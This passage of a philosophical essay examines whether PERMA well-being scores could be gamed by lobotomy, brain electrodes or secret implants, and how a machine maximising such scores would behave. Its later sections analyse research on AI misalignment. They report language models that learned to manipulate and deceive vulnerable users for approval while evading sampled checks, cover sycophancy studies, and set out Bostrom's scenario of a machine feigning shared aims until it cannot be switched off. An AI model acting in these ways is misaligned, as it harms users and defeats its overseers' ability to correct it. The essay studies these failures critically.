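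The idea still has some support. *On the Role of Sensorimotor Experience in Facial Expression Perception* mentions a later analysis of many studies that supports some effect. *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* proposes that the effect depends on whether people feel watched, which could explain why the replication failed. In recent experiments described in *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces*, people with the pen between their teeth rated happy faces more positively, but not neutral or angry ones. None of this suggests that paralysing someone's face into a smile would make them noticeably happier, or that the smile itself would make them miserable.

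Locked-in syndrome is a far more severe paralysis, caused by damage to the brainstem. People who have it are fully conscious but can move almost nothing, often only their eyes. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and her colleagues published a survey of members of the French association for the condition. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* gives the main figures for the 65 people whose answers they analysed. Of these, 72% said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. But only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40% were dissatisfied with their part in social life. 7% wished for euthanasia, and 58% would not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped.

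These people belonged to a patients' association and chose to reply, so they were probably better supported and in better spirits than average. Even so, the finding has held up over time. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed people with the condition for six years. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities*, 39 of them answered in both 2007 and 2013, and nearly 75% reported a stable or improved quality of life. How disabled they were at the start did not predict how they felt at the end.

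If three quarters of a group who can barely move call themselves happy, and even more are content with their relationships, paralysis alone can't rule out well-being. A criterion that rejected the fixed smile only because the face is paralysed would misjudge this group and people with Moebius syndrome. It is also doubtful that the smile's effects would make it fail PERMA. Friendships would suffer somewhat, but a person with a fixed smile could still work, talk and care about things, and might well score respectably on all five elements. The medical evidence therefore supports Aliman and Kester less here than it does for lobotomy. The clearest objection to the smile is that somebody forced it on people.

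### What the questionnaire asks

So far the question has been how these people's lives would go. A psychologist who wanted to know would probably give them a questionnaire, and the obvious choice for PERMA is the one that Butler and Kern (2016), in *The PERMA-Profiler*, constructed for it. They began with more than 700 possible questions, and tested and trimmed them until they had fifteen, three for each element. They added eight more about overall happiness, anxiety, anger, sadness, loneliness and physical health. People answer each on a scale from 0 to 10. For example:

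- Positive emotion: "In general, how often do you feel joyful?"
- Engagement: "How often do you lose track of time while doing something you enjoy?"
- Relationships: "To what extent do you feel loved?"
- Meaning: how far the person leads a purposeful and meaningful life
- Accomplishment: "How often do you achieve the important goals you have set for yourself?"

The score for an element is the average of its three answers. The overall score is the average of all fifteen of these answers and the answer to the question about happiness, sixteen in total. Anxiety, sadness, loneliness and health are scored separately and do not count towards the overall score.

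Every one of these numbers, including those for health, comes from the person's own judgement. Nobody asks the person's friends whether they love her, or her employer what she has achieved. Butler and Kern write that well-being has objective and subjective sides, and that they are concerned with the subjective one, which they hope will complement more objective measures. Their longer list included a question about how many close friends a person has, but it is not among the final 23.

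Seligman accepts that people can be deluded about three of the five elements, but a deluded person gets the same questionnaire score as someone who is right. Nozick's deceived father would give himself a 10 for feeling loved. Someone in the experience machine would score well on all five elements if she could fill in the questionnaire while inside it. So PERMA differs from subjective well-being on these cases in theory but not in measurement.

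### A set of answers

Surgeons did not have this questionnaire in the 1940s, but we can work out how a patient might have answered it. Ruth, an invented patient, has a lobotomy after years of severe anxiety and depression and goes home to her husband. She is calm and pleasant, but she no longer cooks, reads or asks after the children, and she spends most of the day in a chair by the window.

The table gives her scores before the operation and two sets afterwards. In one set, she no longer worries but still knows what has become of her life. In the other, she has also lost insight into her condition. The last column has her husband's answers to the same questions about her. The first column has the averages for Butler and Kern's nearly 32,000 respondents for comparison, most of whom came to the questionnaire through a website about happiness.

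| Element | Average respondent | Ruth before | After, with insight | After, without insight | After, her husband's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 6.7 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Engagement | 7.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Relationships | 6.9 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Meaning | 7.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Accomplishment | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Happiness question | – | 1.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
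| Overall | 7.0 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 3.6 |

If Ruth keeps her insight, she improves a good deal but remains far below average, and her answers are close to her husband's. A pluralistic questionnaire would work here because, although she feels much better, her low scores for engagement, meaning and accomplishment show that something is badly wrong.

If she lacks insight, she scores slightly above the average respondent. She can understand the questions and answer them truthfully. She can report that she often achieves the important goals she sets for herself, because she now sets hardly any. She can handle her responsibilities, since her husband has taken over most of them. She receives help whenever she needs it, and she does lose track of time. The accomplishment questions measure achievement against a person's own aims, which is sensible for most people, but it means that removing someone's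 aims can raise their score.

The numbers are made up, and real patients would vary. Apathetic people might well give low answers to the question about feeling excited and interested in things. But damage to the frontal lobes can cause a loss of insight. The neuropsychologist George Prigatano found that people with brain injuries often rated their social and emotional abilities higher than their relatives did. Butler and Kern also say that researchers still need to test how interventions of any kind affect scores on the questionnaire, and they had ordinary ones in mind.

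An electrode patient might answer much as Ruth does without insight. If the current keeps her mood high, she is likely to take a rosier view of her friendships and work. Among Butler and Kern's respondents, positive emotion correlated with meaning at 0.75 and with accomplishment and relationships at 0.68. Such correlations can arise because people with good friends and useful work feel happier, or because cheerful people judge everything more generously. Answers can also depend on timing. Portenoy's patient might have described her life as wonderful with the dial turned up and as ruined when she begged her family to take the device away.

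The questionnaire works well for the fixed smile because it does not measure facial expression. Paralysing someone's face into a grin would not by itself raise their score, and a contented person with Moebius syndrome would lose no points for being unable to smile.

### Getting used to less

Philosophers and economists worried about contented victims long before PERMA. The political theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He called a preference adaptive if a process people do not notice or control leads them to want only what they can get. Deliberately training yourself to want less, as a Stoic might, does not count, because you control the process.

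Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to poverty. People who have been deprived for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to suppress hopes that would only bring disappointment, so a measure of their satisfaction hides how badly off they are. Sen's best-known evidence is a survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said that their health was poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of widows, who were a notoriously deprived group. Sen concluded that we should look at people's capabilities instead of their satisfaction.

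But the same reasoning can be used to dismiss people who should be believed. Happy people with locked-in syndrome have certainly adapted to their condition, but that doesn't mean their happiness is a symptom of it. Someone who can no longer play football may come to care more about conversation, and this can be a sensible change of mind if they understand exactly what has happened. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) reviewed the research in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* and noted that patients' quality of life is better than caregivers and relatives naturally assume.

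Elster suggested a way to tell the difference. If the fox would want the grapes again once he could reach them, his dislike was only an adaptation. If he has tasted them and learned that he prefers plums, the change will last. This works fairly well for the poor and the oppressed, but it gives the wrong result for lobotomy. Ruth would stay content in her chair even if every opportunity returned, because the fibres a surgeon cuts never rejoin, as Howard (1959) explains in *Open Minds*, a doctor's column in the Spectator. By Elster's test, her contentment looks learned. In her case it is better to ask whether she can still compare her life with alternatives, which people with locked-in syndrome can do but Ruth without insight can't.

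Quality-of-life researchers study a related problem called response shift. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (1999) distinguished three forms. A person's scale may change, so that after a serious illness 7 out of 10 means what 4 used to mean. Her priorities may change, so that friends matter more to her than her career. Or her definition may change, so that "a good life" no longer includes travel. In each case her score can rise without any improvement in what it was supposed to measure.

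One way to detect a changed scale is to ask people after a treatment to rate how they were before it. If a woman rated her life at 5 before an operation and now rates the same period at 2, she is probably using a stricter standard for the past, or remembering it as worse than it was. Another way is to fix the ends of the scale. The Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment does this by asking people to compare their present life with the best and worst periods they have known. *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) used it in interviews with 19 locked-in patients in Poland. Both methods rely on memory. They suit someone whose body has changed, but a brain operation may alter a person's memories or how she feels about them.

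### Relatives and records

Ruth's husband gave her 3.6 when she gave herself 7.3, and he is the better judge here. Relatives knew the patient before the operation, and the surgery has not affected their own insight. But in the locked-in cases, relatives tend to rate the patient's well-being too low, because they imagine how they would feel themselves. They and the staff can also miss suffering. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, about half of the 51 participants said they were in pain, and most of these had not told the clinical staff. So a gap between what a person reports and what others report needs explaining, but it doesn't show who is right.

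Relatives also have their own interests. A family exhausted by years of someone's illness may honestly describe a quiet, docile patient as much better. Someone who wanted good reports could pay the relatives, frighten them, or show them only the patient's good hours. In Yampolskiy's example, nobody would need to persuade the relatives, because everyone has had a lobotomy, and a husband with no insight of his own would see nothing wrong with Ruth.

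Records of behaviour can also mislead, although they seem harder to dispute. The psychiatrist Lawrence Kolb, whom Hare follows, complained that words like "improved" and "recovered" were vague, subjective and often second-hand, so he accepted only detailed case reports or the fact of whether a patient had left hospital. But in his own table, Hare classed four patients as "discharged relieved" although they had left against medical advice and their notes described them as not improved. Freeman's figures likewise depended partly on which hospitals were keen to send people home, since a hospital can raise its discharge rate by lowering its standard for discharge.

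The same is true of other records. A diary can show that Ruth has visitors every week but not whether they come out of duty, and a record of her hours at a workbench doesn't show whether she cares about what she makes. The person in charge can produce both records by ordering the visitors to come and seating Ruth at the bench. Records are most useful when they cover things he has no reason to arrange, such as whether she ever rings a friend without prompting or complains about the food. Once he learns that someone is counting these things, he has a reason to arrange them too.

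## Combining the scores into one target and maximising it

Even someone with accurate scores for all five elements of PERMA has to combine them before comparing two lives. A lobotomised patient who feels calmer but accomplishes nothing has gained on one element and lost on another. Whether the gain makes up for the loss depends on the aggregation rule, which turns the separate scores into one. Aliman and Kester don't choose a rule, and under some rules the electrode would produce the highest combined score.

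### One set of scores, several verdicts

The scores in this table are invented and follow the order of PERMA: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning, accomplishment. The electrode patient gets 100 for positive emotion on the assumption that pleasure has no upper limit. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores.

| Life | Scores | Sum | Sum, each element capped at 10 | Geometric mean | Minimum |
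|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Lobotomy | 9, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 17 | 17 | 2.55 | 1 |
| Electrodes | 100, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 104 | 14 | 2.51 | 1 |
| Manipulated person who reports 10 on everything | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |

The lobotomy fails under every rule, but the electrodes score far above an ordinary life under a plain sum, because 94 extra points of pleasure outweigh the 20 points lost elsewhere. Measuring several goods therefore doesn't rule out manufactured happiness if enough of one good can make up for losing all the others.

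With the geometric mean, the patient with electrodes scores lower than the ordinary life if she has 100 points of pleasure and 1 on each of the other four elements. Her score would equal the ordinary life's if her pleasure reached 7,776. If the current leaves her with 3 on each of the other elements, 100 points of pleasure is already enough to give her the higher score. The geometric mean makes pleasure a poor substitute for other goods, but enough pleasure can still make up for losing them.

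If the combined score is the minimum, pleasure can never make up for a low score on another element. But the minimum also ignores every score except the lowest. Someone with four 10s and a 5 ranks below someone with 6 on everything, and the electrode patient ranks the same as a person who has 1 on every element.

Capping each element's score keeps the advantage of counting every element, and any cap below 26 puts the electrode patient behind the ordinary life. Butler and Kern's questionnaire already caps scores at 10, so an electrode patient who answered accurately would have a lower average than someone living the ordinary life.

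All of these rules still give the person in the last row a better result than the ordinary life. A rule can use only the scores it receives, and someone who has altered her judgement may have altered all five answers at once.

### What the Human Development Index gave up

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced the same choice with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income for each country. Until 2010 the index was an ordinary average, so a country could offset a low score on one component with a high score on another at a fixed rate. UNDP then switched to a geometric mean. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* defends the change, explaining that an improvement in something should count more when you have less of it.

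UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) show that the present index mixes several rules. It multiplies the three components, but the education component is an ordinary average of two measures of schooling, which UNDP treats as substitutes. Income above $75,000 a head, which nine countries exceeded in 2023, adds nothing to the score. For many countries, it hardly matters whether the components are multiplied or averaged. Benin's three scores, for example, are 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550, which have a geometric mean of 0.515 and an ordinary average of 0.525. The two results differ more when one score is very low.

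In NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), the economist Martin Ravallion accepted that the old formula was dubious but thought the new one had its own problems. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income would keep a country's score unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. The amount was about $9,000 per person per year in the richest countries and 51 cents in Zimbabwe, the poorest. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the bottom of the scale that a tiny increase raised the whole product, so a government could have improved its score by letting people die earlier in exchange for almost no extra income. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) adds that the new index values extra schooling at many times its economic returns.

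The same thing can happen within one person's life. Suppose a depressed woman scores 1 for positive emotion and 8 on each of the other four components. A device raises her mood to 10 but lowers each of the other scores to 5. Her sum falls from 33 to 30, so she is worse off with the device if the scores are added. Her geometric mean rises from about 5.3 to 5.7, so she is better off with it if they are multiplied. That may be the right result if she wants the device, but the result is the same if she doesn't. Multiplying the scores, which rules out the electrode for most people, can therefore make it the better option for those who feel worst.

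Zeros are also a problem, because a single zero makes a geometric mean 0. When UNDP measures inequality in schooling, it adds a year to everyone's total so that people who never went to school don't have this effect. On a PERMA scale that starts at 0, a contented hermit who scores 0 for relationships would have an overall score of 0, the same as someone who scores 0 on everything.

### Counting shortfalls

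Economists who study poverty have another way to stop one good from making up for all the others. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2007) uses two kinds of cutoff. The first sets a minimum for each dimension, such as health or schooling, and a person below it is deprived in that dimension. The second sets how many deprivations make a person poor.

If the minimum for each element of PERMA is 4, the lobotomy patient and the electrode patient each fall short on four elements, and the person with the ordinary life falls short on none. The verdict then depends on the second cutoff, which is the number of shortfalls needed to count someone as poor. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes two extremes. At one, a person is poor if she is deprived in anything, which would include the contented hermit. At the other, she is poor only if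 she is deprived in everything, and the electrode patient would pass because she has plenty of pleasure. Any cutoff from one to four shortfalls rules out both operations.

Counting also assumes less about the numbers. Adding questionnaire scores makes sense only if a step from 2 to 3 for meaning is as large as a step from 7 to 8 for relationships, which nobody has shown. Alkire and Foster's simplest measure requires only knowing who is above each line. But it treats someone far below a line the same as someone just below it, so a machine built to reduce the number of people counted as badly off could concentrate on those who were easiest to lift over a line and neglect the rest. *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology* also leaves the lines, dimensions and weights to the user as value judgements.

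### Lopsided lives

Theron Pummer (2017) thinks that no rule of this kind gives pluralists everything they want. *Lopsided Lives* discusses lives that are very rich in some goods and very poor in others. Its main example, the reverse of the electrode case, is a life with no pleasure and a great deal of pain, but any amount of knowledge, friendship and love. Pummer finds it plausible that once the pain reaches some amount, there is a limit to how well such a life can go, however much friendship it contains.

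A pluralist could say that the limit applies only at or above that amount of pain. But then two lives could differ by only a tiny amount of pain, and adding the same amount of friendship to both could make one better than the other by any amount. It is hard to believe that so small a difference could matter so much. Calling the threshold vague may not help, because what is arguably the standard theory of vagueness still implies that the jump occurs between some pair of lives.

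The alternative is to limit how much goods such as friendship and knowledge can add to any life. In Pummer's illustration, going from 5 units of these goods to 200 adds 699 to a person's well-being, while going from 500 units to 20 million adds less than 0.01. He finds this implausible too. Hedonists avoid both problems because they count only pleasure and pain, and he suspects the difficulty may push us back towards hedonism.

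Pluralists face the same choice in reverse if they want to reject the electrode on the grounds that no amount of pleasure makes up for having no friends, work or purpose. The geometric mean has a version of the sudden jump. If the other four scores are exactly 0, the total is 0 however strong the current, but if they are 0.01, more pleasure can raise the total without limit. The cap and the minimum avoid the jump because extra pleasure adds nothing to the total beyond some point.

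For someone designing a goal, the fact that pleasure above the cap adds nothing seems much the smaller problem. Pummer asks which theory of well-being is true, and his argument concerns possible beings who could live for any length of time. A designer needs a standard for human lives, and a machine whose score doesn't rise with pleasure above 10 has no reason to supply more of it. A cap can therefore be sensible in a goal even if it is false as a claim about well-being.

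### When the list leaves something out

The rules so far only rank lives that already exist. Once a machine maximises the total, whatever the list omits matters too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what can happen. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. They make four main assumptions:

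- The person's utility, *U*, rises whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same. The robot's score rises in the same way with each attribute that the goal mentions.
- Resources are limited. A cost function, *C*, also rises with every attribute, and only states of the world with *C* ≤ 0 are possible.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot goes on improving its score until it gets as close as it can to the highest possible one.

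If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the resources this frees to improve an attribute the goal includes. That would raise its score, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable. The main theorem therefore adds the condition that, for any level of utility *u*, the states that satisfy *C* ≤ 0 and have utility of at least *u* form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The condition holds, for example, when each attribute matters less the more of it there is. Under this condition, if a missing attribute can fall far enough, the person ends up at or below *u*, however low *u* is and whichever incomplete goal she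 chose.

PERMA doesn't include autonomy, so the robot might sacrifice it to raise the other scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true value of a life is the sum of six scores, one for each element of PERMA and one for autonomy. No score can fall below 0, and the squares of the six scores can't add up to more than 216, so each extra point on a score uses up more of that limit than the last. An ordinary life with 6 on everything reaches the limit and has a value of 36. A robot that maximises the PERMA sum cuts autonomy to 0, leaving the person with no control over her life, and raises the other five scores to about 6.6. The PERMA sum rises from 30 to 32.9, while the true value falls from 36 to 32.9.

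The philosopher Sven Neth thinks the theorem explains less than it seems to. He points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the harm depends on how far the missing attribute can fall. In the example, if someone started with 2 on all six scores, her value would rise from 12 to 32.9, so the machine would do her a great deal of good while taking away her autonomy. The compactness condition also rules out any utility function with a lowest value, but incomplete goals can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad life can get.

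Neth's simpler condition is that something the goal omits is above its minimum now, and that any possible world in which it was at its minimum would be worse than the present one. If autonomy meets this condition, a machine that maximises PERMA will eventually leave people worse off than they are today. Many people would accept that autonomy meets it, but they need grounds other than PERMA, which gives autonomy no value.

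The model also assumes that more autonomy always uses up resources that could go to other goods. In real life, autonomy and other goods often go together. People who choose their own work tend to find it more meaningful, so a machine might preserve some autonomy for the sake of meaning. That protection would last only until the machine found a way to produce the meaning, or the score for meaning, without the choice. In their summary, the NeurIPS reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also raised doubts about how far the results apply to real settings.

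Adding autonomy to the list would fix this example, but the theorem would then apply to whatever else the list omits. A list can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a machine rewarded even slightly for something that is only a step towards what people want. In its main example, reaching the real goal brings a large reward but is followed by a very long period of little reward, so the machine gets a better average by staying at the intermediate step forever. If hedonists are right that accomplishment matters only because it brings pleasure, a machine with PERMA as its goal could keep people accomplishing things that never please anyone.

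Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting people revise the goal at regular intervals. In their model this reliably improves matters if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly, and always has a goal made up of the attributes people currently care about most. Neth objects that people would have to measure all the attributes, even though they used an incomplete goal because measuring them was difficult. He considers a more modest policy of stopping whenever life seems to be getting worse. Neither remedy suits the electrode case, because people with a current in their pleasure centres may be unable to notice that anything needs revising.

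A designer could also tell the machine to stop once everyone's scores were good enough. Bostrom doubts that this would work, according to Danaher's account for the IEET. A machine that reasons about probabilities can never be certain that it has reached the target, so it may keep acting to reduce a minute chance of failure. If the designer says that a 95% chance is enough, nothing guarantees that the machine will reach 95% by a method people would like. The first objection seems weaker than the second, since setting an acceptable probability already gives the machine a point at which to stop, but an electrode can still be the easiest way to reach even a modest target.

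### Training on approval

Nobody has trained a machine to maximise PERMA across a population, but developers have trained language models on people's approval, a much cruder measure of how well the models serve them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of whatever earns reward. The reward was positive feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get it.

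Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest. Anyone who checked a random sample of conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would be manipulated. It does show that a model can learn to raise its score by manipulating the person who gives it, as the electrode does more crudely.

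A milder and more common problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one set of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and people sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. In 48% of the moral conflicts used to compare 11 models, the models sided with whichever party they were talking to.

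These findings suggest that training on approval causes sycophancy. Developers usually train a model first to predict text, then to imitate good example answers, and only then to produce the answers people prefer. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through every saved version of models whose developers had published the whole training process, and found that most of it arose in the first two stages, before the training on approval. Earlier, one group had found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but a later attempt did not find it in OpenAI's.

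So approval is probably not the main source of the flattery in those models. This doesn't contradict Williams and Carroll, who asked what happens when a developer optimises hard for feedback from users. But ordinary sycophancy is weaker evidence about maximisation than it first appeared, because a model can learn much of it by imitating people.

*Position* (2026) treats sycophancy as a predictable result of rewarding approval, and cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models too flattering. It also describes conversations in which users grew more detached from reality while a model kept affirming their beliefs. It proposes optimising language models for people's well-being. Aliman and Kester made a similar proposal for more powerful machines.

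The remedy helps only if the new measure is harder to manipulate than the old one. If developers replaced the thumbs up with five questions about how the user's life was going, a model could learn to influence those answers too. Developers would need evidence other than the user's verdict. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) collects such evidence for a small task, in which people get a model's feedback on their own writing. The paper measures how good the final text is as well as how much people approve of the model, but there is no equally simple test of how good a whole life is.

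### Would a clever machine make this mistake?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that the worry rests on a contradiction. The title refers to a machine that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. We would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this as the way to universal happiness, yet the people who tell such stories call the machine superintelligent.

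Loosemore argues that a clever machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its reasoning can go wrong and that its designers can make mistakes. When the designers protest that the drip is not what they meant, they give it strong evidence of such an error. The story works only if the machine disregards them and treats its conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and thinks no intelligent system could hold it while knowing how fallible it was.

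Loosemore also suggests adding code that compares the machine's plans with what its designers say they intended. Yudkowsky had already objected that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why it would do that before checking whether they minded. In a longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he answers that Yudkowsky tacitly assumes the machine would put efficiency above everything else, and that a designer could easily give efficiency a lower priority.

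Bostrom replies that a machine can understand an intention without pursuing it. In a passage that Danaher quotes for the IEET, Bostrom adds that the machine could use its knowledge of its designers' intentions to pretend to share their aims until it was too powerful for them to switch off.

Bostrom is right about the logic, because a machine that believes a drip would maximise pleasure may be correct, and knowing that it can be wrong about facts gives it no reason to replace its goal. Loosemore's contradiction arises only if the machine already aims to do what its designers intended, so that their protest counts as evidence of failure. But Loosemore is right that designers can give it this aim, and that Bostrom's examples assume they haven't. The checking code he proposes is sensible, but it adds a rule about consulting people, not another element of well-being.

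Current language models support Loosemore's point about understanding. They learn from huge amounts of human writing rather than reasoning from one explicit definition of happiness, and they can easily explain why nobody who asks to be happy is asking for a forced operation. A crude misreading of "happiness" is no longer the most likely way for such a machine to go wrong.

Their behaviour also supports Bostrom's distinction. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* cites earlier findings that models sometimes abandon correct answers when users press them. The models that Williams and Carroll trained could identify vulnerable users and treat the others properly, but they manipulated the vulnerable ones because training rewarded it. Neither result shows a machine hiding its aims until it has enough power, which is another, more speculative part of Bostrom's reply.

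## Manipulations that would satisfy every item on the list

Someone with enough skill could raise all five PERMA scores by giving people real friends, real work and a real sense of purpose without asking them first. The scores would be accurate, and the people would suffer none of the damage caused by a lobotomy or a permanent electric current in the brain. If this is still objectionable, the objection must be based on something other than low scores.

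### The recluse and the implant

Tom, an invented patient, is 41, lives alone and is miserable. He is too frightened of people to keep a job, and he spends most of the day watching television he doesn't enjoy. During a hernia operation, a surgeon secretly puts a small implant in his brain, and Tom never finds out. The implant reduces his fear of strangers and makes him more curious and persistent, but it doesn't produce pleasure directly. Over the next three years he joins a choir, learns to repair violins, makes several close friends and marries one of them. Musicians travel a long way to use his workshop. He teaches teenagers for free because he wants the craft to outlive him.

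All five elements have risen for Tom, and his wife and customers would confirm it. He also passes most of the tests philosophers have proposed for whether someone is happy for the right reasons. He takes pleasure in things that are real and deserve it, so neither of Feldman's adjustments reduces his score. He is cheerful because of his friends, unlike Beth, whose device made her cheerful whatever her friends were like. He is downcast when a pupil gives up, and he would grieve if his wife died, so Kahane would find little to criticise in his feelings.

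Sumner's theory gives a less certain result. Tom doesn't know about the implant, which matters only if learning about it would change how he evaluates his life. He might feel that a stranger had been living it for him, or he might be grateful. Sumner would also have to decide whether secret surgery undermines autonomy as indoctrination does. Nussbaum's list excludes the case because the surgeon violated Tom's bodily integrity, though Tom has gained on several of her other capabilities.

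Most people would presumably think the surgeon did something terrible. One explanation is that Tom's life is now much better but the surgeon still wronged him. The alternative is that his life has improved less than his scores have, because PERMA leaves out something he has lost.

Hooker's method of comparing similar lives supports the view that the wrong lies in the act. Suppose Tom, Luis and Otto all had the same life before and have the same life now. Tom was given the implant without his consent, Luis asked for it, and Otto had a small stroke that happened to have the same effect on his brain. If all three are now doing equally well, the lack of consent has not made Tom's life worse. Otto did not consent to his stroke either, so Tom differs from him only in that somebody did this to him. Doctors accept that it can be wrong to impose a benefit. They may not force a blood transfusion on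 a competent adult who refuses it, even to save the patient's life.

This explanation oddly implies that the surgeon should have refrained, out of respect for Tom, from doing what was best for him. A rule that only forbids people to implant such devices also gives nobody a reason to stop someone else from doing so. Its defenders can extend it to cover prevention, but they then have to explain what it protects if the supposed victims are better off. They could reply that people have a claim to control their own minds, which is different from a claim to be made better off. That seems reasonable, but it would not constrain a machine whose only goal was to raise well-being.

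People who think the list is incomplete will probably want to add autonomy, perhaps in Hooker's sense of reflective choice among important options. Tom had few options when he was afraid to leave the house and has many now, so adding autonomy in this sense could easily strengthen the case for the implant. The new element would count against the implant only if it concerned Tom's past, perhaps whether he played a part in forming his character. But nobody chooses their upbringing, so someone who became brave because of a brave mother didn't choose that either. Such an element would also make Otto's stroke as great a loss as the secret implant, which is hard to believe.

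Any power the surgeon still has over Tom is a better candidate. If the surgeon can adjust the implant or switch it off, Tom's marriage and work depend on the goodwill of a man he has forgotten. Luis holds his own controls, and nobody controls Otto's brain. A list could reasonably include freedom from this kind of power. But the surgeon could avoid this objection by using an implant that dissolves after three years and leaves its changes in place. That would be less bad but still wrong, even though Tom seems to lack nothing that Otto has once the implant is gone. The remaining objection must therefore be to the surgeon's act.

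### Giving someone new things to love

Tom had little to lose, but the philosopher Richard Arneson considered a man with a good life. The man is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove his desire for all of these and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He would get plenty of each and be more satisfied than before.

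This pill would give him low PERMA scores for accomplishment and meaning, because mindless work and television provide little of either. But a better pill could raise his scores from 8 to 9 on every element by making him love a different husband, different friends and marine biology, for which he has more talent. His new marriage would be as real as the old one, and he would make discoveries that other biologists admire. Sam would be heartbroken, but a pill could raise Sam's scores too.

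PERMA counts relationships as a general good, so it doesn't specify this man's relationship with Sam. The same is true of any list of general goods, and a machine that used one as its goal would have no reason to preserve a marriage if a different marriage scored higher. John Rawls made a similar objection to ranking lives by overall satisfaction, which he thought would turn people into "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty if doing so made their lives more satisfying overall.

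Derek Parfit made a related objection to theories that add up satisfied desires. In his example, someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and gives you a lifetime's supply. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. You have thousands of strong desires and satisfy them all, so these theories imply that the drug has made your life better. PERMA avoids this result because the drug raises none of its elements, but it doesn't avoid the same result for the marine biologist, whose new desires are for the sort of thing on the list.

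One way to avoid both results is to hold that satisfying people's existing attachments is good for them, but creating new attachments and satisfying those is neutral. The pill then makes the man worse off, because he loses Sam and gains nothing that counts as a benefit. Tom's case depends on what he wanted before the implant. If he had always longed for friends but was too frightened to make any, the implant gave him something he already wanted. If he liked solitude and was miserable for some other reason, the implant was more like the pill. This difference seems important, but PERMA scores do not capture it.

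It is harder to say whose attachments count, and when. If only a person's attachments at the moment of decision count, parents should promote whatever their son loves at fifteen, even though they know he will soon love other things. Suppose instead that the attachments that count are those a person would have if nobody intervened, and that the man is about to swallow the pill by accident, thinking it is a sweet. He will soon have the new attachments if we leave him alone, so the theory fails to give us a reason to warn him.

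New attachments are also often good for people. Children develop interests, and adults recover from their first love and marry someone else. A compromise would give new attachments some weight, but less than existing ones, so that only a large gain could make up for losing Sam. This fits ordinary life better, but a good enough pill would pass again. Others might say the two sets of attachments are too different to compare. In that case we would have no reason to be sorry for a friend who took the pill by accident, and no reason for his sake to have prevented it.

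### Does the same person benefit?

The example so far assumes that the man who loses Sam is the same person who gains a new husband. If the pill has changed him so much that he is no longer the same person, the gain goes to somebody else. *Personal Identity*, a handbook chapter on philosophy and psychology, points out that compensating someone for a burden seems appropriate only if the same individual bore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) notes that many people accept maximising the good within one life but think it wrong to do so across several lives. A surgeon who defends a drastic change by its benefits therefore needs the patient to be the same person afterwards.

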